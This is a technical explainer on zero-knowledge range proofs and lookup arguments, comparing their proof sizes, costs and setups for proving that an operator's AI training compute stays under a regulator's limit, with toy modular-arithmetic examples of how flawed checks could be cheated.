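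For example, suppose arithmetic is modulo 101, the table contains the numbers 0 to 3, the limit is 63 and the total is 2. The slack is 61, which is 1 + 4 × 3 + 16 × 3, so the limbs are 1, 3 and 3. If the total were 64, the slack would be −1, which is 100 modulo 101. Three limbs from the table make at most 63, so the operator would have to use a limb outside the table, such as the 6 in 0 + 4 × 1 + 16 × 6 = 100.

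### Ranges that do not divide evenly

The limit of 10^17 units fits in 57 bits, which split into three 16-bit limbs and a nine-bit top limb of at most 511. The operator can enforce that maximum with the same table by looking up both the top limb and 128 times the top limb. A top limb of 511 becomes 65,408, which is in the table, but 512 becomes 65,536, which is just outside it. The example's top limb of 220 becomes 28,160 and passes.

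Both lookups are necessary. Suppose the arithmetic is modulo 101, the table holds the numbers 0 to 15, and the top limb, a, has two bits. The operator would look up a and 4a. The number 76 fails the first lookup but passes the second, because 4 × 76 = 304, which leaves remainder 1 when divided by 101.

A 57-bit range therefore takes five lookups, one more than a 64-bit range. When the SNARK works modulo a 255-bit prime, the regulator may as well use 64 bits. The narrower range matters when the prime is smaller. The proof system Plonky2 uses a prime just below 2^64, so a 64-bit range would accept every number modulo that prime, including negative slacks. A 57-bit range rejects negative slacks unless the total is more than about 180 times the limit.

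The same method works for bounds that are not powers of two. Looking up both a and a + 65,536 − k proves that a is less than k.

### Plookup: comparing sorted lists

Ariel Gabizon and Zachary Williamson published Plookup in 2020, and it became the usual lookup argument for PLONK-type systems. The operator merges the limbs with the table and sorts the result. With limbs 1, 3, 3 and table 0, 1, 2, 3, the merged list is 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 3. Its neighbouring pairs are

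(0,1), (1,1), (1,2), (2,3), (3,3), (3,3).

Three of these pairs are steps from one table entry to the next. The other three repeat a number, once for each limb. The regulator can therefore compare them with a second list, made by writing each limb twice and adding the table's own steps:

(1,1), (3,3), (3,3), (0,1), (1,2), (2,3).

The two lists contain the same pairs in a different order.

If one of the limbs were 6, the second list would contain (6,6), so the merged list would have to contain it too. Each pair in the merged list starts where the previous one ended, and the list must also include the table's steps, so some pair must join 6 to a different number. But the second list has no such pair. This holds however the operator orders the merged list, so the regulator does not need to check the sorting separately.

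Comparing only the sizes of the steps between consecutive values would not prove that every value in the list is in the table. ZKDL Camp's lecture notes, *Lookup Checks*, give the example of a table 1, 4, 8 and a list 1, 5, 5, 5, 8, 8. The nonzero steps in both have sizes 3 and 4, but 5 is not in the table.

Two random challenges reduce the comparison to one equation. The first, β, turns each pair (a, b) into the number a + βb. With β = 2, both lists in the example become 2, 3, 5, 8, 9, 9 in some order. The operator adds the second, γ, to every number and proves that the products of the two resulting lists are equal. Lists with different contents almost always give different products. PLONK already uses this kind of product check to show that values copied between gates match, so Plookup fits into it easily.

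o1Labs' *Plookup in Kimchi*, the documentation of a PLONK-type system, describes some details of a real implementation. The merged list is too long for one column of the circuit, so the software winds it through several columns like a snake and checks that each column continues from the last. If the table is too short for its column, the software repeats the final entry. It also puts random numbers in the last rows of the secret columns, because the regulator sees some values computed from those columns and could otherwise learn something about the limbs.

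The operator has to commit to the merged list, which includes every row of the table. A 65,536-row table therefore takes about as much work for one lookup as for a thousand.

### LogUp: adding reciprocals

LogUp replaces the sorted list with a count of how often each table entry occurs. Haböck (2023), in *Multivariate lookups based on logarithmic derivatives*, derives it from a product. The limbs 1, 3 and 3 give (X − 1)(X − 3)(X − 3). If every limb is in the table, this equals a product over the table entries, each raised to the number of times it occurs: (X − 1)^1 × (X − 3)^2, with powers of zero for 0 and 2. Proving a statement about those powers directly is expensive. Taking the logarithm and then the derivative turns the products into sums and the powers into ordinary multipliers:

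1/(X − w_1) + 1/(X − w_2) + … = m_1/(X − t_1) + m_2/(X − t_2) + …

Here the w_i are the limbs, the t_j are the table entries and the m_j are the counts. For the example, this is

1/(X − 1) + 1/(X − 3) + 1/(X − 3) = 0/X + 1/(X − 1) + 0/(X − 2) + 2/(X − 3).

The operator commits to the limbs and to the counts 0, 1, 0, 2, and then the regulator picks X at random. If X is 5, the left side is 1/4 + 1/2 + 1/2. Modulo 101, 1/4 is 76 (since 4 × 76 leaves remainder 1) and 1/2 is 51, so the sum is 76 + 51 + 51 = 178, which leaves remainder 77. The right side, 1/4 + 2/2, is also 77. To prove the sums, the operator commits to each reciprocal h and shows that h × (X − w) = 1.

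The check fails for the false limbs 0, 1 and 6 with counts 1, 1, 0, 0. At X = 5, the left side is 1/5 + 1/4 − 1, or 55, and the right side is 1/5 + 1/4, or 56. No other counts would make the two sides identical, because the left side has a term that becomes infinite at X = 6 and nothing on the right can match it. The two sides can still be equal at some values of X, but the probability of choosing such a value at random is at most the number of lookups plus the number of table rows, divided by the field size, which is negligible for a 255-bit prime.

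The operator must commit to the counts before it learns X. If it knew that X would be 5, it could set the count for table entry 2 to 98. That adds 98/3, which is −1 modulo 101, and makes the false limbs pass.

Haböck's proof allows the counts to be any numbers, so they need no range checks of their own, but the number of lookups must be smaller than the prime. *Logup*, an explainer of a 2025 note by Lev Soukhanov, shows how a count that reaches the prime wraps around to zero. For example, modulo 101, 101 copies of the false limb 6 would contribute 101/(X − 6), which is 0, so the check would miss all of them.

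The counts also have to stay secret. For a single total, they would give the regulator all four limbs, though not their order.

LogUp helps most when many columns of a circuit use the same table. Haböck estimated from operation counts that it is more than 3.9 times faster than Plookup for 20 columns of 2^12 to 2^18 entries. The two are comparable for a single column. *Improving logarithmic derivative lookups using GKR* (Papini and Haböck, 2023) removes the commitments to the reciprocals. Its version, LogUp-GKR, adds the fractions in layers and checks each layer against the next, so the operator commits to only one extra column, the counts. Soukhanov's variant saves work when a table holds large numbers at small row positions, so it helps little with a range table, where each entry equals its row position. Bulletproofs++, a range proof that does not need a SNARK, also uses sums of reciprocals.

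### When a table is worth using

Plookup and LogUp require work for each lookup and for each row of the lookup table. The table below shows the combined work for 64-bit checks on one total and on the fleet's 16,384 counters.

| Limb width | Lookups per number | Table rows | Lookups plus rows, one total | Lookups plus rows, 16,384 counters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit (bit constraints, no table) | 64 | 0 | 64 | 1,048,576 |
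| 4 bits | 16 | 16 | 32 | 262,160 |
| 8 bits | 8 | 256 | 264 | 131,328 |
| 13 bits | 5 | 8,192 | 8,197 | 90,112 |
| 16 bits | 4 | 65,536 | 65,540 | 131,072 |

For one total, a 65,536-row table takes about a thousand times as many rows as the bit constraints it replaces. A 16-row table seems to halve the work, but each lookup takes more computation than a bit constraint. In LogUp, for instance, the operator also commits to a reciprocal, a full-size random number, and this can take ten times as long as committing to a small number. Hafezi, Anthoine and colleagues (2026) warn in *SoK: Lookup Table Arguments*, a survey of the field, that a lookup argument may add more work than it saves when there is only one range to prove.

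The fleet's counters need 65,536 lookups with 16-bit limbs, compared with about a million bit constraints. Counting both lookups and table entries, the total is almost the same with 8-bit limbs and lowest with 13-bit limbs. Five 13-bit limbs cover 65 bits, but the extra bit is harmless because these checks only need to exclude negative counters.

By this count, an 8-bit table takes less work than bit constraints when there are at least five numbers to check, and a 16-bit table does when there are at least 1,093. If each lookup or table row takes three times as much work as a bit constraint, these break-even points rise to 20 and 3,781. The fleet has far more numbers to check than either. If a circuit already has a range table for other purposes, checking one total adds only four lookups. A proof of a whole training run would probably already have such a table.

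The operator's overall gain depends on the rest of the circuit. If the circuit opens a Poseidon commitment for each accelerator, lookups can save at most about a fifth of the constraints. If a random weighted sum links the outside commitments to the circuit instead, an 8-bit or 16-bit table would reduce the total from 1.08 million constraints to about 160,000 rows, including one constraint per counter to join the limbs and one for the weighted sum. Hafezi and colleagues likewise advise that a lookup argument may bring no meaningful gain if only a small part of the secret data goes through the table.

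### Preparing a table once

Four lookups use at most four rows of a table, so nearly all of LogUp's counts are zero. The cq lookup argument (short for "cached quotients"), by Eagen, Fiore and Gabizon (2022), skips the unused rows.

To prove that the table's side of the LogUp equation is correct, the operator has to divide one polynomial by another and commit to the quotient. The quotient is a weighted sum of fixed polynomials, one for each table row, and a row's weight is zero if its count is zero. The fixed polynomials depend only on the table, so anyone can compute commitments to them in advance. The operator then multiplies the commitment for each row it used by that row's weight and adds up the results. Preparing a table of N rows takes time proportional to N log N, but after that the proving time depends only on the number of lookups.

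This works because cq uses KZG commitments, which can be added together like Pedersen commitments. KZG needs a trusted setup at least as large as the table. Hafezi and colleagues calculate that a table with 2^32 rows would take about 2^37 group operations to prepare, or days on a powerful server. By the same formula, a 65,536-row table takes about a million operations. The table always contains the numbers from 0 to 65,535, so a regulator could prepare it once and use it for all operators and reporting periods.

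### Using a table that nobody writes down

*Unlocking the Lookup Singularity with Lasso* (Setty, Thaler and Wahby, 2024) removes the need to commit to the table if the table has enough structure, as a range table does. In a table of the numbers 0 to 3, the row whose position has bits x_0 and x_1 contains x_0 + 2·x_1. During the proof, the regulator needs the value of this formula at a random point, which need not correspond to any row. At x_0 = 5 and x_1 = 7, for example, the value is 19. The regulator can calculate this directly, without a commitment to the table. For a table with 2^128 rows, the formula has only 128 terms.

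Lasso also splits each number into limbs, so that a lookup in a huge table becomes several lookups in small subtables. For each limb, the operator commits to the row it read, the value it found there and how many times it had read that row before. For the limbs 1, 3 and 3, the counts of earlier reads are 0, 0 and 1. The operator also commits to the final number of reads for each row. For rows 0 to 3, these are 0, 1, 0 and 2, the same as LogUp's counts. A comparison of two lists, similar to the one in Plookup, then confirms that every read returned the value stored in that row.

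With c limbs per number, m numbers and a table of N rows, the operator commits to about 3·c·m + c·N^(1/c) values. For 16,384 counters of 64 bits, that is 458,752 values with four limbs per counter, or 395,264 with eight. With the bit method, the operator would commit to about a million bits. Lasso's advantage is somewhat smaller than these counts suggest because bits are especially quick to commit to, as Setty and colleagues acknowledge. But Lasso's values are small too, and a SNARK's other overhead grows with the number of constraints.

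Lookup arguments save the most on wide ranges. Setty and colleagues count at least 129 constraints for an ordinary 128-bit check, and Lasso replaces these with a single lookup. An operator that counted single FLOPs could check its 87-bit slack in the same way. Lasso works with any commitment scheme for multilinear polynomials (those in which no variable is squared), including schemes with a transparent setup.

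The original versions of cq and Lasso were not zero-knowledge, but Hafezi and colleagues list later versions that are. An operator who wants to keep the total secret would need one of the later versions, because the originals could leak information about the limbs.

### Totals in 31-bit fields

Lookups are common in hash-based SNARKs that use 31-bit primes, such as 2^31 − 1. Hafezi and colleagues report that Stwo and SP1, two zero-knowledge virtual machines, use LogUp, and that RISC Zero uses Plookup but plans to move to a LogUp-based method.

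The fleet's total is too large for such a prime, so the circuit stores it as limbs and adds them column by column, as in addition on paper. If T_i, S_i and L_i are the 16-bit limbs of the total, the slack and the limit, the claim that T + S = L becomes four equations, for i from 0 to 3:

T_i + S_i + c_i = L_i + 2^16·c_(i+1).

Here c_i is the carry into column i. The first and last carries, c_0 and c_4, must be 0. Lookups check the limbs of T and S, and the constraint c(c − 1) = 0 ensures that each of the other carries is 0 or 1. Neither side of an equation can then exceed 131,071, so the equation cannot hold only because a number wrapped around.

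If the circuit leaves the carries unchecked, an operator can prove a false claim. For example, a circuit might use four limbs from the table 0 to 3 and work modulo 101, with a limit of 60 and a total of 100. The true slack is −40, which is 61 modulo 101, so the operator supplies the limbs 1, 3, 3, 0. In the first column, the total's limb of 0 plus the slack's limb of 1 must equal the limit's limb of 0 plus 4·c_1. The operator satisfies this by setting c_1 to 76, because 4 × 76 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 101. Setting the next two carries to 95 and 100 satisfies the remaining equations. Every limb is in the table, yet the total is 40 over the limit. Requiring each carry to be 0 or 1 prevents this, because neither value satisfies the first column's equation.

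Adding up the whole fleet produces larger carries. Each column contains 16,384 limbs, whose sum is below 2^30 and still below the prime. A carry c can be as large as 16,383, which takes 14 bits. The operator looks up both c and 4c in the 65,536-row table, the same method that enforces a narrow top limb. Looking up c alone would allow a 16-bit carry, which can exceed the prime when multiplied by 2^16. A fleet of more than about 32,000 accelerators would have to add its counters in batches.

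LogUp's random challenge, X, also needs a larger field. If X were a 31-bit number, a false limb could pass with a probability of up to 1 in 16,000 for 65,536 lookups and as many table rows. The usual solution is to choose X from an extension field, where each element consists of several 31-bit numbers. With four numbers per element, the probability falls to about 1 in 2^107.

### Benchmarks and the choice of scheme

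*A Comparative Performance Analysis of Modern Zero-Knowledge Lookup Arguments* (Yu, 2025), a master's thesis at National Taiwan University, compared six schemes on range checks. The tests ran on an Apple M4 computer with ten processor cores. Tables had up to 8,192 rows, with 2 to 16 rows for each lookup, so the largest test had 4,096 lookups.

| Scheme | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time |
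|---|---|---|---|
| Plookup | Over 20 s at 8,192 rows | 672 bytes | 1–12 ms |
| cq | About 4 s at 8,192 rows | Constant | 1–4 ms |
| LogUp-GKR | 10–116 ms in most tests | Grows with the logarithm of the table size | 10–40 ms |
| Lasso | 30–70 ms in most tests | 20,160 bytes at 4,096 rows | 10–40 ms |

The two schemes that are fastest for the operator produce larger proofs that take the regulator longer to check, though 40 milliseconds is still short. Preparing the 8,192-row table took about 90 seconds for cq, 3.2 seconds for Plookup and about 0.1 seconds for Lasso. Caulk, a predecessor of cq, took 34 minutes to prove 4,096 lookups because its work grows with the square of the number of lookups.

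Lasso's proofs were larger when the limbs were of unequal size. Yu split numbers into 4-bit limbs, so an 11-bit range had limbs of 4, 4 and 3 bits, and a 12-bit range had three limbs of 4 bits. The 11-bit proof was 24,256 bytes, about 4,000 bytes more than the 12-bit proof. An operator using a similar implementation would again do better to round a 57-bit range up to 64 bits.

The differences in speed are partly due to the software. Yu wrote much of the code from scratch, and the Lasso and LogUp-GKR implementations use several processor cores within a single proof. The tests also measured the lookup arguments alone, without the circuit that would join the limbs and check the total. If Plookup's time grows as N log N, this implementation would need over three minutes for a 65,536-row table.

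Yu recommends LogUp-GKR for small tables and Lasso for large ones. With two rows per lookup, Lasso became faster once the table had 128 rows. With 8 or 16 rows per lookup, it was already faster at 64 rows. Yu's thesis describes the higher ratios of rows to lookups as having more lookups, but by its own definition they have fewer, so the results suggest that more lookups per row favour LogUp-GKR. A fleet's counters would make 512 lookups for every row of an 8-bit table, far more than Yu tested.

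Hafezi and colleagues advise checking compatibility before comparing speed. The lookup argument and the SNARK must work in the same field, which rules out cq for systems with 31-bit primes. The lookup argument and the SNARK must also be able to share a commitment to the limbs. Groth16 has no built-in way to do this, so developers need a commit-and-prove version of it. In a PLONK-type system, developers can build the lookups into the main proof, which makes the proof smaller but makes the lookup and SNARK software depend on each other.

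Among compatible schemes, the survey recommends the Lasso family for large tables with a simple structure and the cq family for large tables without one. Range tables have a simple structure, so a compute limit gains little from cq's ability to handle arbitrary data. The main choice for the fleet's counters is between Lasso and LogUp with a table of 256 to 8,192 rows, which many SNARKs already support. Lasso is more attractive if the operator counts single FLOPs and needs 87 bits.

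## Which other range proofs are shorter or faster than Bulletproofs?

Bulletproofs++ is shorter and faster than Bulletproofs and keeps the same kind of commitment and the transparent setup. SwiftRange and VeRange mainly reduce the regulator's checking work. BFGW has constant-size proofs but needs a trusted setup, Sharp lets a cheating operator commit to fractions, and HashWires needs a trusted party to form the commitment.

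The savings hardly matter for a single proof about the fleet's slack, where they are a few hundred bytes and a few milliseconds. They add up if nothing bounds the counters and the operator has to prove 16,384 ranges. It also matters whether a scheme's commitments can be added, because the regulator needs a commitment to the sum.

### Bulletproofs+: hiding inside the halving

A Bulletproof hides the bits before the halving rounds begin, by mixing random lists into them. This requires several extra commitments and scalars. *Bulletproofs+* (Chung, Han and colleagues, 2022) moved the hiding into the halving rounds. Each message in a round has its own random factor, so the operator sends only one group element, a commitment to the bits, before the halving starts.

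The halving works on a weighted inner product, which multiplies the product of the first entries by y, the product of the second entries by y², and so on, then adds the results. With y = 3, the weighted inner product of (1, 2) and (4, 5) is 1 × 4 × 3 + 2 × 5 × 9 = 102. Bulletproofs also use powers of y to merge the conditions on the bits, but they put the powers into one of the two lists. Powers used as weights are easy to halve. For lists of four, the weights are y, y², y³ and y⁴, and the last two are y² times the first two, so the operator can multiply the second half of one list by y² and use the first two weights for both halves.

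The rounds still take 2·log2(n) group elements. A last step proves knowledge of the two remaining numbers without revealing them, which takes five more elements. The commitment to the bits brings a 64-bit proof to 18 elements, or 576 bytes, compared with 672 for a Bulletproof. The saving is 96 bytes however many numbers the proof covers, as Monero (2020) noted for payments with several outputs, so the fleet's aggregated proof would shrink only from 1,568 to 1,472 bytes.

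Bulletproofs+ is about as fast as Bulletproofs. Chung and colleagues call the amount of computation comparable, and their measurements at 64 bits show proving 6.2 percent faster and checking 5.8 percent slower, according to Wang, Chau and Liu in *SwiftRange*. *Comparing Bulletproofs+ and Bulletproofs*, by suyash67 (2020), gives a more favourable estimate of 20 percent faster proving and 16 percent faster checking. Since the security assumption and the commitments are also the same, an operator gains little by switching.

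### Bulletproofs++: larger digits and one list

*Bulletproofs++* (Eagen, Kanjalkar and colleagues, 2024) writes the hidden number in a base larger than 2. For example, a 64-bit number has 16 hexadecimal digits, each from 0 to 15. To show that every digit is in the table 0 to 15, the proof uses the same sum of reciprocals as LogUp.

In hexadecimal, the running example's slack of 6.2 × 10^16 units is 00DC44ABE8130000. The operator commits to the digits and to how often each value occurs. Here 0 occurs six times, 4 occurs twice and eight other values occur once each. The operator can leave out the count for 0, which follows from the rest. Base 16 suits a 64-bit range because the number of digits equals the number of table entries. A smaller base would need more digits, and a larger one would need more counts.

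The other saving comes from committing to one list instead of two. In a Bulletproof, the second list is the first with 1 subtracted from each entry, so committing to both is partly redundant. Bulletproofs++ replaces the inner product of two lists with the sum of the squares of one list. It halves that list by adding the challenge times the second half to the first half. The usual halving would not work because it multiplies the first half of one list by the challenge but divides the first half of the other by it, so two identical lists would become different.

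For example, if the list is (3, 1) and the challenge is 2, the folded list is the single number 3 + 2 × 1 = 5, whose square is 25. The old sum of squares was 9 + 1 = 10. Before seeing the challenge, the operator committed to two further numbers, 2 × 3 × 1 = 6 and 1² = 1. The regulator can check the fold because 10 + 6 × 2 + 1 × (2² − 1) is also 25. (The real protocol also gives the squares weights, as Bulletproofs+ does.)

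A 64-bit proof takes 416 bytes. On one thread of a 1.8 GHz Intel laptop processor, a C implementation using Bitcoin's elliptic curve made such a proof in about 4 milliseconds and checked it in 0.9 milliseconds. Proving was about five times faster than with Bulletproofs, and checking was about three times faster. For 32 aggregated ranges, proving was 9.5 times faster and checking was 5.5 times faster. Compared with an implementation of Bulletproofs+ on the ristretto255 curve, a single proof was about three times faster to make and 2.2 times faster to check. These ratios partly reflect differences between the programs and curves.

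The fleet's 16,384 counters have 262,144 hexadecimal digits in total. With one list of public elements instead of two, the regulator would process about 262,000 elements, an eighth of the 2.1 million for an aggregated Bulletproof. Doubling the number of counters adds about 64 bytes, so the whole proof would be roughly 1.3 kB.

Bulletproofs++ accepts ordinary Pedersen commitments, so the regulator can still multiply the fleet's commitments to get a commitment to the total. It also supports batch verification and joint proofs by several companies. Its main disadvantage is that its software is less mature. The speed tests used a reference implementation, while Bulletproofs libraries have been used for years, and researchers have already found and fixed serious errors in them.

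### SwiftRange and VeRange: less work for the regulator

SwiftRange also commits to one list, but it still uses binary digits. If the hidden number x has bits b_0, b_1, …, then g^x is the product of g, g², g⁴, g⁸, …, each raised to the power of its bit. The existing commitment to x is therefore also a commitment to its bits.

To show that the b_i are bits, the operator uses a new public element g_i for each one, raised to the power b_i − b_i². This exponent is zero if b_i is 0 or 1, so g_i disappears from the product. The list (1, 5, 0, 0) also adds up to 11, but its second entry gives the exponent 5 − 25 = −20, so that entry's g_i stays in the product. Raising the original commitment to the power of a random challenge prevents the operator from using one part of the equation to cancel an error in the other.

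The operator sends the bits only in masked form, as b_i + m_i·y, where the m_i are random and y is a challenge chosen later. Rounds that each halve this list then shrink it to eight numbers. Each round adds four group elements to the proof, instead of the two in Bulletproofs, because the equation contains squares. SwiftRange proofs therefore grow faster with the bit length than Bulletproofs do.

Wang and Liu's *FlashSwift* combines this halving with a method from an earlier scheme, Flashproof. The table shows proof sizes in bytes from the two papers, except for the 128-bit FlashSwift figure, which follows from the formula. The sizes include an extra bit for each curve point.

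| Scheme | 16 bits | 32 bits | 64 bits | 128 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulletproofs | 546 | 610 | 674 | 739 |
| Bulletproofs+ | 450 | 514 | 578 | 643 |
| SwiftRange | 481 | 610 | 738 | 867 |
| FlashSwift | 417 | 546 | 674 | 802 |

An operator that counts in units of 10^17 FLOPs needs only a 32-bit range, and at that size a SwiftRange proof is as short as a Bulletproof. If the operator counts single FLOPs, it uses a 128-bit range, and the SwiftRange proof is 128 bytes longer than the Bulletproof.

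To check a 64-bit SwiftRange proof, the regulator processes 81 group elements, compared with 147 for Bulletproofs. Wang and colleagues measured 550 milliseconds for proving and about 98 for checking, using single-threaded Java code on an Apple M1 Pro with the BN-128 curve. Bulletproofs took about 1.4 times as long to prove and twice as long to check under the same conditions. The times are high because the Java code was only meant for comparison. According to Wang and Liu, 64-bit FlashSwift proofs are 3.2 times as fast to check as Bulletproofs.

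An aggregated SwiftRange proof for the fleet would have 79 elements, or about 2.5 kB. To check it, the regulator would process about 1.07 million elements, half as many as for Bulletproofs. A Bulletproofs++ proof would be smaller and quicker to check.

*VeRange* (Zhou and Chau, 2025) presents range proofs designed for blockchains, where users pay a fee for each step of the checking computation. The setup is transparent, and security depends on the discrete logarithm problem being hard. According to the abstract on IACR's website, the regulator must compute c·√(N/log N) powers for an N-bit range, where c is a small constant. If N is 64 and the logarithm is in base 2, that is about 3.3c powers. For Bulletproofs, the number grows in proportion to N.

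For T aggregated proofs, the number of powers is on the order of √(TN/log(TN)) + T. With 16,384 counters of 64 bits, the square root is about 229, so the T term would account for most of the work, with roughly one power for each accelerator's commitment. By this measure, VeRange is the most attractive scheme for a regulator that checks thousands of unbounded counters, although the formula leaves out constants and ordinary arithmetic. Zhou and Chau ran it on the Ethereum blockchain and found that it had the fastest checking and lowest fees of any range proof based on discrete logarithms. A regulator that checks proofs on its own computer pays no such fees, and even the fleet's single aggregated Bulletproof takes only about 24 seconds to check.

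### BFGW: bits in a polynomial

Boneh, Fisch, Gabizon and Williamson described their scheme, BFGW, in 2020. The operator builds the hidden number one bit at a time, from the top bit down, doubling the running value at each step and adding the next bit. For a slack of 11, which is 1011 in binary, the running values are 1, 2, 5 and 11. The operator has to prove that

- the first value is 0 or 1
- each later value minus twice the one before it is 0 or 1
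- the last value is the committed slack.

Four values built in this way can reach at most 15, so a slack of −5 has no valid list.

The operator makes a polynomial f that takes these values at four chosen points. Modulo 101, the points can be 1, 10, 100 and 91, because each is ten times the one before it and ten times 91 returns to 1. The operator sets f(91) = 1, f(100) = 2, f(10) = 5 and f(1) = 11, and the middle condition becomes that f(X) − 2·f(10X) is 0 or 1 at the points 1, 10 and 100. Random weights combine the conditions into one polynomial that must be zero at all four points, which is true exactly when X⁴ − 1 divides it. The operator commits to the quotient, and the regulator checks the division at one random point.

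With KZG commitments, an opening proof, which shows that a polynomial has a certain value at a point, is always the same size. A BFGW proof consists of two commitments, three values and two opening proofs. It takes about 288 bytes on the curve that Zcash uses, whether the range has 64 bits or 128. The regulator's work with group elements doesn't grow with the range either. Christ and colleagues name BFGW and Sharp among the most efficient range proofs.

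The accelerators' commitments can still be added. The KZG setup publishes g and g^s, where s is the setup's secret. If h is g^(s−1), the Pedersen commitment g^x h^r is also a KZG commitment to the polynomial x + r(X − 1), whose value at X = 1 is x. The accelerators could sign Pedersen commitments that use this h, and the regulator could multiply them together to add the committed values, then check one BFGW proof on the slack. If the accelerators used another curve or another h, the operator would have to make a separate KZG commitment and prove that it contains the same value as the Pedersen commitment.

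The trusted setup creates a risk here beyond forged proofs. Someone who kept s would also know how g and h are related, so they could open any commitment to any number. The regulator can protect itself by taking part in the setup ceremony, which would be small because the parameters need to be only slightly longer than the range.

BFGW is less suitable if the operator needs a separate proof for every counter, because at 288 bytes each, the fleet's proofs would take 4.7 MB.

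### Sharp: sums of squares

An integer is a sum of four integer squares exactly when it is not negative, so the operator can prove that the slack is not negative by showing that it is such a sum. A slack of 7, for example, is 4 + 1 + 1 + 1. Wang and colleagues credit Groth with observing that three squares are enough for 4x + 1 when x is not negative. For x = 7, this gives 29 = 16 + 9 + 4. The operator then needs only three extra hidden numbers instead of 64 bits.

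This reasoning fails if numbers can wrap around. Christ and colleagues give an example modulo 5, where −1 appears to be a sum of squares because 0 + 1 + 4 + 4 = 9, which has the same remainder as −1. Older schemes avoided this with integer commitments in groups based on RSA, which need a trusted setup. *Efficient Range Proofs with Transparent Setup from Bounded Integer Commitments* (Couteau, Klooß and colleagues, 2021) made ordinary commitments work by having the prover also show that the hidden numbers are small, so that the squares cannot wrap around. The method needed unusually large curves, with elements of 352 or 416 bits. Sharp, published in 2022, reduced the proof size by about two thirds on 256-bit curves.

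An operator can sometimes pass the test for small numbers with a large one. In the test, the regulator sends a challenge, the operator replies with the challenge times the hidden number, plus a random mask, and the regulator rejects large replies. But some large numbers act as fractions. Modulo 101, for example, 57 acts as 13/2, because 2 × 57 = 114 leaves remainder 13. If the challenge is 2, the reply before masking is 13, which is small. If the challenge is 3, the reply before masking is 70, which is too large. The cheat works for even challenges, and an operator that computes its challenges with a hash can retry until it gets an even one.

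Sharp therefore has relaxed soundness. It guarantees only that the hidden number is a fraction with a small denominator that lies in the range or a tiny distance outside it. Wang and colleagues consider this an obstacle for confidential payments, which have strict security requirements.

For a compute limit, the weakness is harmless if sealed hardware bounds the counters and signs them. Their sum is then a whole number, and so is the slack (the limit minus the sum). If an operator exceeds the limit, the slack is a negative number of moderate size, which in a 256-bit group cannot also equal a small positive fraction.

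This can matter if the operator makes its own commitments. In the earlier example modulo 101, an operator hid 10 units of work with a false counter of 91, which an ordinary range proof on each counter would reject. With Sharp, the operator could use two false counters, 57 and 34, which act as the fractions 13/2 and 1/3. Both fractions are positive and within the range, and for each fraction x, 4x + 1 is a sum of three squares, as required. For 13/2, the sum is 27 = 25 + 1 + 1, and for 1/3 it is 7/3 = 16/9 + 4/9 + 1/9. But 57 + 34 = 91, so together the two counters again cancel 10 units of work.

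This happens because the denominators multiply when the regulator adds the commitments, and the combined fraction is no longer small compared with 101. In a 252-bit group, the product of the denominators would have to be roughly 170 bits or longer. A few dozen false counters, each with a denominator below 150, could reach that, and the operator could retry each proof separately. One batched proof for all the counters should prevent the attack, because a single challenge would have to suit every denominator.

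Sharp can also remove the weakness by adding an element from a group of unknown order. RSA groups need a trusted setup, while class groups don't, but Wang and colleagues cite research suggesting that even 3,392-bit class groups barely match the security of a 256-bit curve.

### HashWires: chains from a trusted issuer

HashWires, from 2021, uses only a hash function. To commit to a number k, an issuer picks a random seed and hashes it k times. The final value is the commitment, and the issuer gives the seed to the prover. To prove that k is at least t, the prover hashes the seed k − t times and reveals the result. The verifier hashes that value t more times and checks that it matches the commitment.

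A compute limit requires a proof that the total is "at most" the limit, not "at least", so the issuer has to commit to the complement, which is a fixed maximum minus the total. If the maximum is 15 and the limit is 10, the total is within the limit exactly when the complement is at least 5. A total of 8 has a complement of 7, so it is within the limit.

As a toy hash, take the remainder of x² + 3 after division by 101. Starting from a seed of 5, seven hashes give

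5 → 28 → 80 → 40 → 88 → 71 → 95 → 39.

The commitment is 39. The operator hashes the seed twice (7 − 5 = 2) and reveals 80. The regulator hashes 80 five times and gets 39, so the complement is at least 5. If the total had been 11, the complement would have been 4 and the commitment 88. The operator would then need a number that gives 88 after five hashes, but the seed gives 88 after only four. With a real hash function, finding such a number would mean running the hash backwards, which is infeasible.

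The issuer has to be trustworthy because the same value can be a commitment to several numbers. For example, 39 is a commitment to 7 with seed 5, to 6 with seed 28, and to 4 with seed 40. An operator that made its own chain could make it long enough to pass. Sealed metering hardware could act as the issuer by hashing the complement of its counter and signing the result.

A single chain would be far too long for the running example, because computing 10^17 hashes at a billion a second would take more than three years. HashWires therefore uses a short chain for each digit. A larger number can still have a smaller last digit, as 352 does compared with 349, so the issuer also commits to a few lower numbers, which for 352 are 349 and 299. For every number up to 352, at least one of these three has digits that are all at least as large. To prove "at least 345", for example, the operator uses 349.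 No chain in this example needs more than nine hashes. A proof for a 64-bit number can be about 300 bytes, and its security does not depend on the discrete logarithm problem being hard.

Hash-chain commitments cannot be added, so the regulator cannot combine 16,384 of them into a commitment to the fleet's total. A trusted device needs the total before it can issue the commitment. The guarantee processors in the flexHEG proposal could share their counts, and one of them could make the chain. But a device that has both the total and the limit could sign a statement of whether the total is below the limit, so the chain is useful mainly when the regulator sets or changes the limit after the commitment is issued.

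Alternatively, each accelerator could issue a chain for its own counter, and the operator could prove that every counter is within an equal share of the limit. In the running example, the average counter is 38 percent of that share, so the operator would be unable to prove this only if some accelerator did more than about 2.6 times the average work. The 16,384 proofs would total about 5 MB.

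## How do the methods compare on proof size, checking cost and setup?

For a single 64-bit slack, the most practical methods differ by only a few hundred bytes in proof size and a few milliseconds in checking time, but they differ more in setup. Bulletproofs need no trusted setup, BFGW and PLONK need a universal one (a single ceremony covers all circuits up to a maximum size), and Groth16 needs a new ceremony for each circuit. Proof size and checking time matter more, and the methods rank differently, when the operator has to prove a range for each of the 16,384 counters.

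### One 64-bit range

Christ and colleagues ran four methods on the same server, with a 24-core AMD EPYC 7443P processor and 512 GB of memory, and took the median of 100 runs. A Bulletproof took 11.96 milliseconds to make and 2.51 to check. BFGW with KZG commitments took 12.6 milliseconds to make and 5.7 to check, and Groth16 took about 34 and 4. HashWires took under 0.2 milliseconds to make a proof and at most 0.01 to check it, but it needs a trusted issuer to form the commitment.

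Some entries in their tables come from other machines. Sharp reports 1.17 milliseconds for proving and 0.75 for checking on a MacBook Pro with a 2.3 GHz Intel Core i7. HashWires reports 6.5 milliseconds for proving and 0.94 for checking with Bulletproofs, using vector instructions, which let a processor work on several numbers at once. The 192-byte size for Groth16 also comes from HashWires and applies to Zcash's curve, while the Groth16 timings come from software that normally uses a different curve. The 576-byte size for BFGW is twice the size calculated by counting its elements, so a more compact encoding is probably possible.

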